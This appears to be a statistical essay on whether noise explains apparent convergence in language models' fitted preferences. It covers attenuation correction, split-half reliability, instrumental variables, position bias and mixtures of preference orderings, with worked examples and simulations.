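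Among recent models, consistency is high even at small sizes. The seven models in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* had an average held-out accuracy of 0.944. The best model averaged 0.956, and the lowest accuracy for any model on any one topic was 0.889. Qwen3.5-9B, which has about nine billion parameters, scored 0.936, while the far larger DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.934.

The questions may have been easier than those in the 2025 study. Three of the four topics concern numbers of lives saved, by religion, nationality or animal species, and a large difference in numbers can determine the choice whatever the model's preferences between the groups. Accuracy was lowest on the fourth topic, policy proposals, at 0.921, about the same as GPT-4o's on the 500 mixed outcomes. Even so, it seems a model no longer has to be large to give predictable answers, and any noise that separated weak models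 from strong ones in 2024 may be much smaller among current models.

### How these measures differ from reliability

Decisiveness, cycles and held-out accuracy cannot be used as the reliability term in Spearman's formula, because each depends on more than whether repeating the measurement would give the same fitted utilities.

Random answers score above 50% on decisiveness, because in 20 fair coin flips the more frequent side comes up 58.8% of the time on average. Mazeika and colleagues' simulated coin-flip model had an average confidence of 58.7%, compared with 90.3% for GPT-4o. A model that always answered "A" would score exactly 50%, lower than the coin, because pooling the two orders turns every pair into a tie. A model that chose a favourite in each pair arbitrarily and stuck to it would have a confidence of 100%, but a different set of pairs would produce unrelated utilities. Mazeika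 and colleagues acknowledge that decisiveness alone could reflect such arbitrary choices, which is one reason they also look at cycles and held-out accuracy.

A low cycle rate rules out most such arbitrariness but not dependence on wording. A model that always preferred the outcome with the shorter description would never produce a cycle, yet its ranking would change completely if someone rewrote the descriptions at different lengths. Frequent cycles don't imply unreliable utilities either. The model with a standard deviation of 0.1 would produce cycles in nearly a quarter of triplets if it answered each question once, but with 13,000 answers per outcome its utilities would have a reliability of 0.97.

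Held-out accuracy comes closest to reliability, because it tests the fitted list on new pairs. If the true and fitted utilities follow bell curves, and the held-out choices reflect the true order without error, then accuracy $A$ and reliability $R$ are related by

$$A = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin\sqrt{R}}{\pi}.$$

The formula comes from the probability that two correlated lists put a random pair of outcomes in the same order, and $\sqrt{R}$ is the correlation between the fitted utilities and the true ones. An accuracy of 75% corresponds to a reliability of 0.5, and GPT-4o's accuracy of 92.0% corresponds to about 0.94. Errors in the held-out choices lower the accuracy, so on these assumptions GPT-4o's reliability is at least 0.94, as long as the wording stays the same.

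The formula is much less useful for weak models, because their held-out choices are noisy. With a standard deviation of 0.1 and 717 independent answers per outcome, reliability is 0.64. But the estimated utilities would predict the majority of 20 answers on a new pair only about 58% of the time, excluding ties, and even the true utilities would do so only about 60% of the time. Applying the formula to 58% would give a reliability of 0.06 instead of 0.64. A weak model can therefore look almost random on this measure even if its utilities largely recur when estimated again. In that case, noise would explain less of its low similarity to other models than the accuracy suggests.

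Held-out accuracy also misses anything that stays the same across the fitted and held-out questions, so the model that prefers shorter descriptions would score close to 100%. To find out how much of a list stays the same when the wording changes, researchers have to measure the same model again with new prompts, as Mazeika and colleagues did in their robustness checks. They checked two models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, which rank first and sixth by MMLU score among the 21 in the similarity matrix. They report no such checks for the models in the lower half, where the noise would have to be for the objection to hold.

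## How can the correlation be corrected, and when does correction fail?

Noise multiplies the true correlation by $\sqrt{R_u R_v}$, so dividing the observed correlation by the same factor should recover it:

$$\hat\rho = \frac{r}{\sqrt{\hat R_u\,\hat R_v}}.$$

Statisticians call this the attenuation correction, and the hats mark estimates. The observed correlation comes directly from two lists of fitted utilities. Researchers have to measure each model at least twice to estimate the reliabilities, and most problems with the correction arise in this step.

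### The procedure for one pair of models

Suppose a researcher has 20 answers from each of two weak models on each of several thousand pairs of outcomes, and wants to know how similar the models' preferences are, apart from the noise in their answers.

1. Choose the replicates, that is, decide what should change between one measurement and the next: the sampled answers, the pairs, the wording, or all of them.
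2. Divide each model's answers into two halves that differ in that respect.
3. Fit utilities separately to each half, which gives two lists per model.
4. Correlate the two lists from the same model.
5. Convert that correlation into the reliability of a full-length list with the Spearman-Brown formula.
6. Fit utilities to all the answers, correlate the two models' lists, and divide by the square root of the product of their reliabilities.

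The two halves have the model's true utilities in common and, if the split is a good one, nothing else. Their covariance is therefore $\mathrm{Var}(t)$, and their correlation is the reliability of a half-length list. A list fitted to half the answers has about twice the error variance of one fitted to all of them. If the halves correlate at $h$, the reliability of the full list is

$$R = \frac{2h}{1+h}.$$

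Both halves need equal numbers of answers in each option order. Suppose one half contained all the answers with the horse listed first, and the other half contained all the answers with the kayak listed first. A model that always picks the first option would then favour opposite outcomes in the two halves, and its reliability would look much too low.

In the invented example with a constant true correlation of 0.8, the weak models had a reliability of 0.3 and an observed correlation of 0.24. The two halves of each model's answers would correlate at about 0.18, which the formula converts to 0.3. Dividing 0.24 by $\sqrt{0.3 \times 0.3}$ gives the true correlation, 0.8. The next table shows what happens if the researcher misjudges both reliabilities by 0.1.

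| Correlation between halves, each model | Estimated reliability, each model | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.11 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| 0.18 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The first result is impossible, since a correlation cannot exceed 1. The last would lead the researcher to conclude that weak models really are less alike than strong ones.

Errors of this size can easily arise by chance. With 500 outcomes, the correlation between two halves has a standard error of about 0.04, so an estimate of either 0.11 or 0.25 is possible, though the estimates for both models would rarely be off by this much in the same direction. If the 500 outcomes are treated as a random sample of those the researcher might have used, the combined sampling errors give the corrected value of 0.8 a standard error of about 0.17. For the two strong models, with reliabilities of 0.95 and an observed correlation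 of 0.76, the standard error is about 0.02.

The corrected result also depends partly on how the answers happen to be split into halves. In *Correcting Bias When Using Latent Regressors*, a paper on political surveys, Jerzak and Jessee (2025) recommend repeating the split many times and taking the median of the corrected results. An occasional split whose halves barely correlate can greatly distort an average. They flag or discard splits with a half-to-half correlation of zero or less.

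Taking the median across splits removes the variation caused by how the data happen to be divided, but not the noise in the answers, which all the splits share. Discarding failed splits makes very noisy models look more reliable than they are, because the remaining splits are those in which the halves happened to agree.

The Spearman-Brown formula assumes that halving the data exactly doubles the error variance. A Thurstone fit on half the pairs may more than double it, since the fit must estimate 1,000 parameters with only about 18 comparisons for each outcome. The formula would then understate the reliability of the full list, and the correction would be too large. Jerzak and Jessee avoid this step by correcting the half-length scores instead. A half-length list from one of the two weak models would correlate at about 0.14 with one from the other. Dividing by the half-length reliability,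 0.18, again gives 0.8 if neither number is rounded first.

### The choice of replicate

The corrected correlation also depends on what the researcher allows to vary. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 30% of the variance in a weak model's fitted utilities comes from tastes that stay the same under any wording, 20% from reactions to the particular wording, 15% from quirks on particular pairs, and 35% from random sampling of answers. Suppose also that the other model has the same mix and that the observed correlation is 0.24.

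| What changes between the two measurements | Estimated reliability | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled answers only | 0.65 | 0.37 |
| Sampled answers and pairs | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Sampled answers, pairs and wording | 0.30 | 0.80 |

The arithmetic in every row is correct. The 0.37 describes how similarly the models respond to one fixed set of prompts, including the odd responses those prompts provoke. A researcher who wants to compare preferences that don't depend on the prompt needs the last row. Someone who resampled the same prompts would find fairly repeatable utilities and wrongly conclude that noise explained little of the low correlation.

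The convenient ways to estimate reliability overstate it. A researcher can split existing answers or existing pairs into two halves without asking the models anything new, whereas using new wordings requires new data. If an adaptive procedure picked the pairs, the halves are not fully separate, because earlier answers in one half influenced which pairs ended up in the other.

In one extreme case, Li and Ni tested 15 open models, with 135 million to 7 billion parameters, on 2,365 multiple-choice science questions. They took each answer directly from the probabilities that the model assigned to the option letters, so repeating a prompt always gave the same answer. The reliability estimated from repeats alone would therefore have been 1 for every measurement.

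They then tested 32 combinations of instruction wording, option order and number of solved examples in the prompt, and looked at which questions each model got right. The reliability of a single combination did not exceed 0.65 for any model, and it was 0.04 for the two smallest models, which scored near chance.

Those models were answering factual questions, so the figures don't apply directly to preferences. They show that weak models can be far more sensitive to the prompt than strong ones. The noise objection depends on this difference if random sampling of answers adds as little error as the 2025 study's design suggests. But reliability was only loosely related to capability. Llama-3.2-3B answered 78% of the questions correctly but had a reliability of only 0.34.

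### Replicates and named conditions

Some features of a test change the answers without being noise, and Li and Ni propose a rule for deciding which features to average over. A feature is a replicate, and should be averaged over, if its setting isn't part of the reported result and its settings are interchangeable. If the setting is part of the result, as in "two-shot accuracy" (accuracy with two solved examples in the prompt), the feature is a protocol, and researchers should report each setting separately. They should classify the features before the analysis so that the data can't influence the choice.

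One of their comparisons shows how averaging over a protocol's settings can hide a reversal. On the science questions, Llama-3.2-3B beat Qwen2-1.5B by 3.8 percentage points with no solved examples, but lost to it by 16.6 points with two. Averaging the two settings put Qwen2-1.5B ahead by 6.4 points. They found 16 such reversals across four benchmarks, and averaging produced a single winner in 15 of them.

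A claim that models' preferences are converging doesn't specify a wording or an option order, so both count as replicates under the rule. Forced choice is a protocol if researchers report "forced-choice preferences", and so is an assigned role such as politician. Language is harder to classify because the claim doesn't specify English, but a model's answers in two languages may differ systematically, in which case one couldn't substitute for the other.

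Li and Ni advise treating a doubtful feature as a protocol, because separating two settings that agree loses only some statistical power. This advice is cautious for ranking models but less so for judging the noise objection, because treating wording as a protocol removes its effects from the noise, raises the estimated reliability, and shrinks the correction. A researcher who wanted to find convergence could therefore get closer to it by classifying more features as protocols, which is a good reason to follow Li and Ni's other advice and decide the classification in advance.

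### What happens when the estimated reliability is near zero

Li and Ni's paper is mainly about the instability of the correction. Their first example uses CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs with 500 training images in each of 100 classes. They trained image classifiers and gave each image two difficulty scores, one based on the size of the classifier's error early in training and the other on how much its confidence in the correct label fluctuated during training. They averaged each score over two training runs with different random seeds, correlated the two scores within each class, and applied the attenuation correction.

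The corrected correlation was above 1 in magnitude in 70 of the 100 classes. Some estimated reliabilities were slightly negative, which can happen when two runs agree less than expected by chance. To get a number in every class, any product of reliabilities below one billionth was replaced with one billionth, and the largest corrected correlation was about 24,000.

Low reliability is probably not the only reason for so many impossible values. In 97 of the classes, both reliabilities passed a lenient significance test. The two scores also came from the same training runs and shared some of their errors, which inflates the correlation. The true correlation between the scores seems to be around 0.9, so even a small error upward pushes the estimate past 1. Li and Ni present these values only to demonstrate the failure.

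An obvious remedy is to compute the observed correlation from one set of seeds and the reliabilities from another. Li and Ni prove that the mean squared error, the average squared distance between the estimate and the truth, is still infinite. To see why, square the corrected value. Because $\hat R_v$ is less than 1,

$$\hat\rho^2 = \frac{r^2}{\hat R_u \hat R_v} \ge \frac{r^2}{\hat R_u}.$$

If $\hat R_u$ has some chance of falling in any small interval just above zero, roughly in proportion to the interval's width, then the average of $1/\hat R_u$ includes a multiple of

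$$\int_0^{\delta} \frac{dt}{t} = \infty.$$

Separate seeds make the numerator independent of the denominator, but the denominator can still be at or near zero. The proof covers only cases where both estimates are positive, and it doesn't require the noise to be normally distributed.

An infinite average can come from events too rare to observe in practice. For a model with a reliability of 0.3 and 500 outcomes, two halves would give a reliability estimate of zero or less about once in 30,000 tries. With a reliability of 0.1, this would happen about once in eight tries. The infinite average therefore matters little for moderately noisy models, but it matters a great deal for models that answer almost at random.

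### A correction that can decline

Li and Ni's alternative adds two safeguards. The first is a significance test of each reliability. It compares how much the outcomes' average scores differ from one another with how much the replicates of a single outcome disagree, using two quantities called the mean square between outcomes (MSB) and the mean square within them (MSW). With pure noise, the ratio MSB/MSW should be close to 1, and the estimated reliability is

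$$\hat R = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{MSW}}{\mathrm{MSB}}.$$

If either model's ratio is at or below the 90th percentile of the ratios that pure noise would produce, the method leaves the observed correlation uncorrected and labels it "declined".

If both reliabilities pass, the method divides by an upper confidence bound for each, a value that should be at or above the true reliability 90% of the time:

$$U = 1 - \frac{1-\hat R}{q}.$$

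Here $q$ comes from a standard statistical table and approaches 1 as the number of outcomes grows. The method sets any result beyond 1 to 1. If the noise is normally distributed with the same variance for every outcome, the corrected value has at least an 80% chance of being no larger in magnitude than the value the true reliabilities would give.

They tested the method on simulated data with a true correlation of 0.4, reliabilities of 0.2 and three replicates, repeating each simulation 2,000 times.

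| Simulated units | Mean squared error, uncorrected | Mean squared error, their method | Share of runs declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 94% |
| 50 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 87% |
| 100 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 75% |
| 500 | 0.105 | 0.048 | 12% |

The method mostly returned the uncorrected value with 50 units or fewer. With 500 units, the number of outcomes in the 2025 study, it usually made a correction and more than halved the error. The square roots of the errors in the last row are 0.32 and 0.22, so the estimate was still typically off by more than half the true correlation.

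The safeguards matter at different sample sizes. At a reliability of 0.1 and with 20 units, removing the significance test raised the error from 0.185 to 0.471. At a reliability of 0.2 and with 500 units, removing the test did not increase the error, but dividing by the point estimates instead of the upper bounds raised it from 0.046 to 0.063. For preference studies with hundreds of outcomes, the upper bounds would matter more than the test.

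The method worked less well when the true correlation was high, as it would be for weak models if the noise objection is right. With a true correlation of 0.8 and 50 units, its error was 0.42, barely below the uncorrected estimate's 0.43. Another method, which sets a minimum reliability by simulating new data, had an error of 0.29.

Fitted utilities may also violate Li and Ni's assumption of equal noise, which the plain correction doesn't need. The best and worst outcomes on a list can have larger errors than those in the middle, because more of the choices about them are lopsided. Li and Ni's method checks whether noise rises or falls steadily with the score, so it would miss a pattern with more noise at both ends. In their simulations of strongly unequal noise, the upper bounds covered the true reliability in only 79% to 84% of runs, instead of the intended 90%.

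### Why caution can look like convergence

The correction changes the results most for weak models, where it is also least reliable. Treating each pair cautiously can therefore create a misleading trend across all the pairs. The next table shows the results of applying each treatment to the invented models with a constant true correlation of 0.8. It assumes 500 outcomes, two replicates and reliability estimates that equal the true values.

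| Pair | Observed correlation | Plain correction | Division by upper bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two weak models | 0.24 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Two middling models | 0.48 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Two strong models | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Dividing by upper bounds removes most of the false rise but leaves an increase from 0.64 to 0.80. If the weak models failed the significance test, their pair would stay at 0.24 while the strong pair rose to 0.80, and the models would seem to converge slightly more than they did without correction. When a value is declined, the data can't determine the true correlation, so the value should not be plotted against capability as an estimate.

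How often the method can correct a pair depends on how reliable the two models are. With 500 outcomes and two replicates, a model's estimated reliability has to exceed about 0.11 to pass the test. A model with a true reliability of 0.3 would almost always pass, but one with 0.1 would pass a little less than half the time. Because both models have to pass, the method would correct only about one in five pairs in which both have a true reliability of 0.1.

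Confidence intervals show the uncertainty but don't reduce it. Li and Ni tried one designed for ratios, and at a reliability of 0.2 its average width was about 1.9, nearly the full range from −1 to 1.

Adding replicates helps far more than improving the formula. With ten replicates, each worded differently if wording counts as noise, the weak models would have a reliability of 0.81. Overestimating both reliabilities by 0.1 would then give a corrected value of 0.71, and underestimating them by 0.1 would give 0.91, compared with 0.6 and 1.2 for a single measurement.

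An error in one model's estimated reliability affects the corrected correlation for every pair that includes that model. In a matrix of 21 models, underestimating one reliability inflates 20 correlations. Because pairs share these errors, a smooth trend after correction is weaker evidence than it would be if the errors were independent, and a few badly measured weak models could produce or hide it.

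### Errors that two models share

So far the two models' errors have been unrelated. If they correlate at $c$, the correction changes the observed correlation into

$$\rho + c\,\sqrt{\frac{(1-R_u)(1-R_v)}{R_u R_v}}.$$

The extra term grows quickly as reliability falls. With $c = 0.1$, a small correlation between errors, it adds 0.23 for two models with a reliability of 0.3, but only 0.005 for two with 0.95. The corrected correlation would be 1.03 for the invented weak pair and about 0.81 for the strong pair. A researcher might conclude that models' preferences become less similar as the models become more capable.

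Li and Ni found the same effect in a simulation of two scores from the same training runs. The true correlation was 0.7 and the reliability of a single run was 0.5. With two runs, a correlation of 0.3 between the two scores' errors raised the estimate by 0.15, and a correlation of 0.6 raised it by 0.29. Each doubling of the number of runs halved the overestimate. In their real data on image difficulty, the errors of the two scores from the same run correlated at 0.28, close to the simulated value of 0.3.

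When two language models react alike to a phrase or a pair of outcomes, those reactions count as shared errors only if wordings and pairs are treated as replicates. In that case, if both models are asked the same questions in the same words, the shared reactions make the observed correlation too high. Reliabilities estimated across different wordings exclude these reactions, so dividing by them to correct the correlation enlarges the excess.

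The remedy is to correlate utilities from different replicates, for example one model's utilities under the first wording with the other model's under the second. Two wordings give two such correlations, which the researcher can average. Each model's reliability is then the correlation between its own utilities under the two wordings. No Spearman-Brown step is needed if each list of utilities comes from one complete measurement.

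Li and Ni corrected their image scores in this way, taking one score from one training run and the other from a second, and estimating both reliabilities from two further runs. Across all 50,000 images, their method raised the correlation from 0.64 to 0.88. The plain correction gave between 0.89 and 0.98, depending on which run supplied which number. Nobody knows the true correlation, so the agreement between these figures is reassuring but doesn't show that they are right.

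Dividing by a reliability can't replace separate replicates, because shared errors add to an estimate and dividing only rescales it. In another simulation, Li and Ni tracked moving points through noisy position readings and tested whether each step tended to continue in the direction of the last. An error in one reading made the step before it too long and the step after it too short, or the reverse, so steadily moving points seemed to keep turning back. The estimates were off by 0.44 on average. When Li and Ni compared each step in one set of readings with the next step in an independent set, and then corrected for reliability, the estimates were off by only 0.0007 on average.

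### Using one measurement as an instrument for another

Economists have a related method for correcting the error in surveys and experiments that measure people's preferences. In *Experimenting with Measurement Error*, Gillen, Snowberg and Yariv (2019) used repeated surveys of students at the California Institute of Technology, who were paid in a way that encouraged careful answers. They replicated three classic experiments and found that the results changed substantially once they allowed for measurement error.

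Their technique treats two measurements of the same thing as instrumental variables for each other. An instrumental variable is one that moves with the true value of a noisy measurement but has nothing to do with its error. Suppose $u$ and $u'$ are two lists of utilities from one model, fitted to different replicates, and $v$ is a list from another model. The ordinary regression slope of $v$ on $u$ is $\mathrm{Cov}(u,v)/\mathrm{Var}(u)$, and noise in $u$ inflates the denominator. The instrumental-variable slope is

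$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(u',v)}{\mathrm{Cov}(u',u)} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(t,s)}{\mathrm{Var}(t)}.$$

The errors disappear from both parts because no list is multiplied by itself. For the two weak models, whose true utilities have a variance of 1, the ordinary slope is 0.8/3.33, or 0.24, and the instrumental-variable slope is 0.8.

With a second list $v'$ for the other model, the corresponding estimate of the true correlation is

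$$\hat\rho = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(u,v')}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Cov}(u,u')\,\mathrm{Cov}(v,v')}}.$$

If the two lists from each model have equal variances, this is the attenuation correction with different replicates in the numerator. The researcher can swap the replicates' roles and combine the results to use all the data.

Jerzak and Jessee show that the plain instrumental-variable slope is too large when the lists are standardised first, because it undoes an increase in spread that standardisation has already removed. In a survey of 3,059 Americans, they measured political knowledge with four factual questions and related it to a belief that voting is a duty. The ordinary slope was 0.42 and the plain instrumental-variable slope was 1.14. Their split-half correction gave 0.62, near the 0.67 from a statistical model that estimated everything together.

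For two language models with standardised utilities, noise in the outcome variable also affects the plain slope, which equals $\rho\sqrt{R_v/R_u}$. This slope equals the true correlation $\rho$ when the two models are equally reliable. For a weak and a strong model with a true correlation of 0.8, it would be 1.42 with the weak model as the predictor and 0.45 with the strong one. A researcher who runs the regression in both directions can still recover the true correlation by taking the square root of the product of the two slopes.

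The second measurement has to come from the same model as the first. In labour economics, *Measuring What Cannot Be Surveyed* (2026) used two Anthropic models' ratings of occupations as instruments for each other, assuming that their errors were independent. This can work when both models are rating the same external fact. In a study of convergence, however, two models may differ because their preferences differ, so using one as an instrument for the other would assume the shared preferences that the study is meant to test.

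Instruments don't solve low reliability either. If two measurements of a model barely correlate, $\mathrm{Cov}(u',u)$ is close to zero, and the slope can take almost any value. *One Instrument to Rule Them All (2021)* concludes that standard inference should be trouble-free when an instrument is used to correct for measurement error, provided reliability is reasonably high. Jerzak and Jessee recommend checking the instrument's strength with an F-statistic, which economists often require to be at least 10. With 500 outcomes, the F-statistic is about 49 for a model whose two measurements correlate at 0.3 and about 5 if they correlate at 0.1.

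## Is inconsistency an error, or part of what a model prefers?

The attenuation correction treats any disagreement between two measurements of a model as error around a stable preference. The algebra works for any repeatable average, but the result describes a model's preferences only if the model has preferences. Suppose a model picks a horse over a kayak in 11 answers out of 20. It may firmly prefer the horse but often fail to pick it, it may hardly care which it gets, or it may prefer the horse in some contexts and the kayak in others.

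### Three models behind the same answers

The table gives invented choice probabilities for one model of each kind. Half the questions are asked during a chat about farming and half during a chat about a seaside holiday.

| Model | Horse over kayak, all answers | Farming chat | Seaside chat | Horse over an asteroid strike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm preferences, but guesses on 90% of questions | 55% | 55% | 55% | 55% |
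| Weak preferences | 55% | 55% | 55% | 73% |
| Firm preferences that depend on context | 55% | 95% | 15% | 99% |

The guessing model never gets above 55%, even when the alternative is an asteroid strike, because it uses its preferences on only one question in ten and guesses on the rest. The model with weak preferences does better on the asteroid question because the gap in utility is five times as large. With enough answers and a record of the context, researchers could tell all three apart.

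But carelessness could also shrink all of a model's utilities in proportion, instead of making the model guess on some questions. The scale problem would then return, because the model's choices would be identical to those of a model with weak preferences.

It's also unclear where in a language model a firm preference could exist if the model's answers don't express it. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, show that a model's method of drawing its next word is exactly a random utility model. The scores that the model computes for "A" and "B" are the utilities, and temperature sets the size of the random part. For a given prompt, those scores are fixed. If they are nearly equal, they contain no firm preference for random sampling to obscure. Anyone who claims that the model has firm preferences but reports them badly needs other evidence, such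 as clearer choices under another wording or after the model has had time to reason.

### Why an indifferent model has no true correlation

A model that is indifferent between all 500 outcomes has the same true utility for each, so it has no ordering to compare with another model's. The variance of its utilities and their covariance with any other model's are both zero, so the formula for the true correlation gives 0/0, which is undefined.

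The fit would still return a list of utilities, but the list's reliability and its observed correlation with any other list would both be close to zero. The correction would therefore produce a ratio of two numbers determined by chance.

If weak models have no preferences and later models acquire ones that match those of other models, the observed correlation might rise from about 0 to 0.76. More careful measurement of the earlier models could not have uncovered the similarity, because it did not exist yet. The noise objection therefore requires weak models to have preferences already. If they have none, the convergence reported by Mazeika and colleagues is real, although it consists of models acquiring the same preferences rather than models with different preferences coming to agree.

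Few models are likely to be exactly indifferent. When preferences are slight, the true correlation is defined but can be misleading. Suppose two weak models rank all outcomes identically, but each picks the better of two typical outcomes only 51% of the time. Their true correlation is 1, but they give the same answer to a question only 50.02% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. If two strong models share a ranking and each picks the better outcome 95% of the time, they agree on 90.5% of questions.

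A corrected correlation would be 1 for both pairs, so it would show no convergence even though behaviour changed a lot. Researchers who correct correlations should therefore also report how strong the preferences are.

### Does a constant "A" express indifference?

In Appendix G of the 2025 study, Mazeika and colleagues argue that models have learned to use position bias to express indifference. A forced choice has no neutral answer, so a model without a preference might settle on one letter. In their main example, GPT-4o chooses between a car and $3,000 and answers "A" whichever order the options are in, but it chooses consistently when the amount is $10,000 or $1,000. They also fitted utilities to many models' answers with and without averaging over the two orders. Averaging predicted held-out choices markedly better, which they consider strong evidence for their interpretation.

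The example shows that GPT-4o has more than a liking for the letter "A", which alone would have produced "A" at every price. But it only places the point of indifference somewhere between $1,000 and $10,000. If GPT-4o were exactly indifferent between $3,000 and the car, and preferred more money to less, it should prefer $3,500 to the car. If it still answered "A" in both orders at $3,500, either its tendency to answer "A" would be hiding a small preference, or it would have no settled ranking of cars against money in that range.

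A constant bias could produce the same pattern, because it changes a choice only when the two options are close in value. Buchanan and Foster found something like this when twelve models chose between investment portfolios. Moving an option could change the value a model attached to it, but this affected the model's choices only when it was nearly indifferent between the options.

The better held-out fit does not distinguish between the two explanations either. If a model has a strong position bias, its answers in a single order mostly reflect position. Averaging over both orders cancels much of the bias, so the fitted utilities should predict better even if the model was never indifferent.

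The argument is weakest for small models, where order effects are most common. Mazeika and colleagues report the test with the car only for GPT-4o. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) describes two explanations for why the order of options changes answers to multiple-choice questions. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka attribute the effect to uncertainty between a model's top choices, which fits the indifference interpretation. Zheng and colleagues attribute it to a bias toward particular labels. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites a bias toward "A" across 43 models that persisted when researchers randomized the order of the options, which supports the label explanation.

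A habit of choosing by position can hide a preference. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) examines experiments on whether language models favour text written by language models. When Llama 3.1 70B judged product descriptions that it had written itself, position decided its choice on 72% of the items. It chose the model-written text 63% of the time overall, but 83% of the time on items where it made the same choice in both orders. The items that position decided may have been closer calls, so 83% could overstate its general preference. GPT-3.5 chose the first of two texts 11% of the time in one run of a test and 49% in another run on the same day, which is hard to explain if it always signals indifference by choosing the same position.

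If a small model answered "A" in both orders when comparing a kayak with an asteroid strike, it would either have a strong habit of answering "A" or have no preference about the asteroid strike. Neither case would resemble GPT-4o's near-tie, but averaging over both orders would give 0.5 in all three.

### When models may decline to choose

Researchers can also give models the option of expressing no preference. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) offered 24 models two extra answers, "Equal Preference" and "Depends". In one task, the models compared 16 abstract values, such as truthfulness and privacy. In the other, they chose between actions in 3,000 concrete dilemmas that put those values in conflict.

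On the abstract comparisons, the share of neutral answers ranged from 48.2% to 100% across models. Qwen-3-8B mostly answered "Depends", which suggests that its preferences vary with context, whereas Gemma-3-4B answered "Equal Preference" in about 70% of cases, which suggests indifference.

When Llama-3.1-405B had to choose in both tasks, its abstract ranking of the values correlated at only about 0.2 with the ranking implied by its choices in the dilemmas. Allowing neutral answers in the abstract task, and ranking the values using only the remaining choices, raised the correlation to about 0.7. The comparisons that the model would have skipped apparently contained little information about its preferences. When models could also give neutral answers in the dilemmas, the correlation for many of them fell to about zero or below, because few choices remained to rank the values from.

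The relationship between capability and agreement across the two tasks also depended on whether neutral answers were allowed. Among 16 models with scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the rank correlation was −0.2 when both tasks required a choice (p = 0.47), 0.58 when only the abstract task allowed neutral answers (p = 0.02), and −0.04 when both did.

A neutral answer doesn't prove indifference, since a model may have learned to hedge. "Depends" is a more natural reply to a question about truthfulness and privacy than to one about a horse and a kayak, so these rates may not apply to the outcomes in the 2025 study. But the rates are a reason to doubt that every forced answer reflects a settled preference.

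### One model, several orderings

If a model's preferences change with context, a single list of utilities describes only their average. In the extreme case, a model has two opposite orderings and uses each half the time. Averaged across contexts, every choice probability is then 0.5, and the model looks indifferent although it has firm preferences in every context.

In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) looked for such mixtures in seven open models. The models compared every pair among 50 items in each of four tasks: which joke is funnier, whom a runaway car should hit, which city has more people, and which isotope has the longer half-life. Each pair appeared in both orders and under four wordings.

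They first tested whether one ordering plus noise could explain the answers. Suppose a model picks $x$ over $y$, and $y$ over $z$, at least half the time. If every item's utility has the same kind of independent random error, then

$$P(x \succ z) \ge \max\big(P(x \succ y),\,P(y \succ z)\big).$$

Nearly all combinations of model and task violated this rule by more than sampling error could explain. The models' preferences were still significantly intransitive when the researchers held the wording and option order fixed.

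However, the rule doesn't cover the 2025 study's version of the Thurstone model, because that version gives each outcome its own variance. Suppose $x$, $y$ and $z$ have mean utilities of 2, 1 and 0, with standard deviations of 10, 0.3 and 0.3. The model picks $x$ over $y$ 54% of the time and $y$ over $z$ 99% of the time, but $x$ over $z$ only 58% of the time. These choices break the rule even though the mean utilities form a single ordering. A complete cycle is stronger evidence against a single ordering, because the outcome with the higher mean wins more than half the time whatever the variances. GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, produced a cycle when it chose to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete.

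Chawla and colleagues then fitted a mixture of up to five Bradley-Terry orderings, with some chance of a random answer. On the dilemmas about the car, the effective number of orderings ranged from 1.0 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B. For human respondents it was 2.6. The highest figure is doubtful, because in simulations the method worked well with up to four orderings but less well with five. In most cases, the mixture predicted held-out pairs at least as well as a single ordering did.

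The extra orderings aren't necessarily preferences. Fitting Qwen 2.5 14B's answers about half-lives took about 4.5 of them, even though half-lives have a correct order. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third among the 50 cities in two orderings and 41st in its main one. Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion, but they interpret several orderings of moral choices as a sign of several value systems. The statistical fit can't justify that distinction, and they acknowledge that it doesn't separate multiple orderings from errors correlated across items.

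Their comparisons between models suggest that apparent convergence depends on whether overall rankings or component orderings are compared. On the car dilemmas, Qwen 3.6 35B and GPT-OSS 20B had similar overall rankings even though some of their component orderings disagreed. DeepSeek-R1 14B and GPT-OSS 20B had dissimilar overall rankings but shared some orderings.

Models could seem to converge just by changing how often they use each of their preference orderings. Suppose two models have the same two unrelated orderings, and one uses the first ordering 80% of the time while the other uses it 20%. Their average utilities correlate at roughly 0.47. If the second model also moves to 80%, the correlation becomes 1, although neither model has acquired a new ordering. The models' overall choices really do converge, and attenuation correction would not remove this convergence because both averages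 are repeatable.

### Changing the context or the instrument

Sometimes researchers can control the context themselves. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) collected more than 1.2 million choices from five models in five deployment contexts, such as writing a news article or a video script. Rankings across all 50 outcomes stayed mostly stable, but utilities within more subjective categories shifted substantially. Exchange rates, meaning how much of one outcome a model would give up for another, also shifted substantially, by a median factor of 2.47 according to *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*. Rankings may therefore look more stable on a list that runs from asteroid strikes to cloud storage than on a list of contested political outcomes.

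That last study, Jason Hung's comparison of five instruments, used 15 outcomes that concern AI systems, including shutdown, loss of memory and human oversight. It repeated every measurement five times. Only five of the eight models gave complete enough answers for the main analysis, which divided the variance in the scores as follows.

| Source of variance | Share |
|---|---|
| Outcomes that all models favour or reject under every instrument | 17.9% |
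| Instruments that rank the outcomes differently for all models | 29.7% |
| Differences between models that persist across instruments | 2.7% |
| Differences between models that depend on the instrument | 18.6% |
| Differences between repeats | 31.1% |

If a model's true preference is whatever stays the same when the instrument changes, then a single measurement with one instrument captures very little of what distinguishes one model from another (its reliability is 0.051). Using five instruments with five repeats each raises the reliability to 0.348. Doubling the repeats would raise it only to 0.378, while doubling the instruments would raise it to 0.516. Reaching 0.80 would take about 38 instruments.

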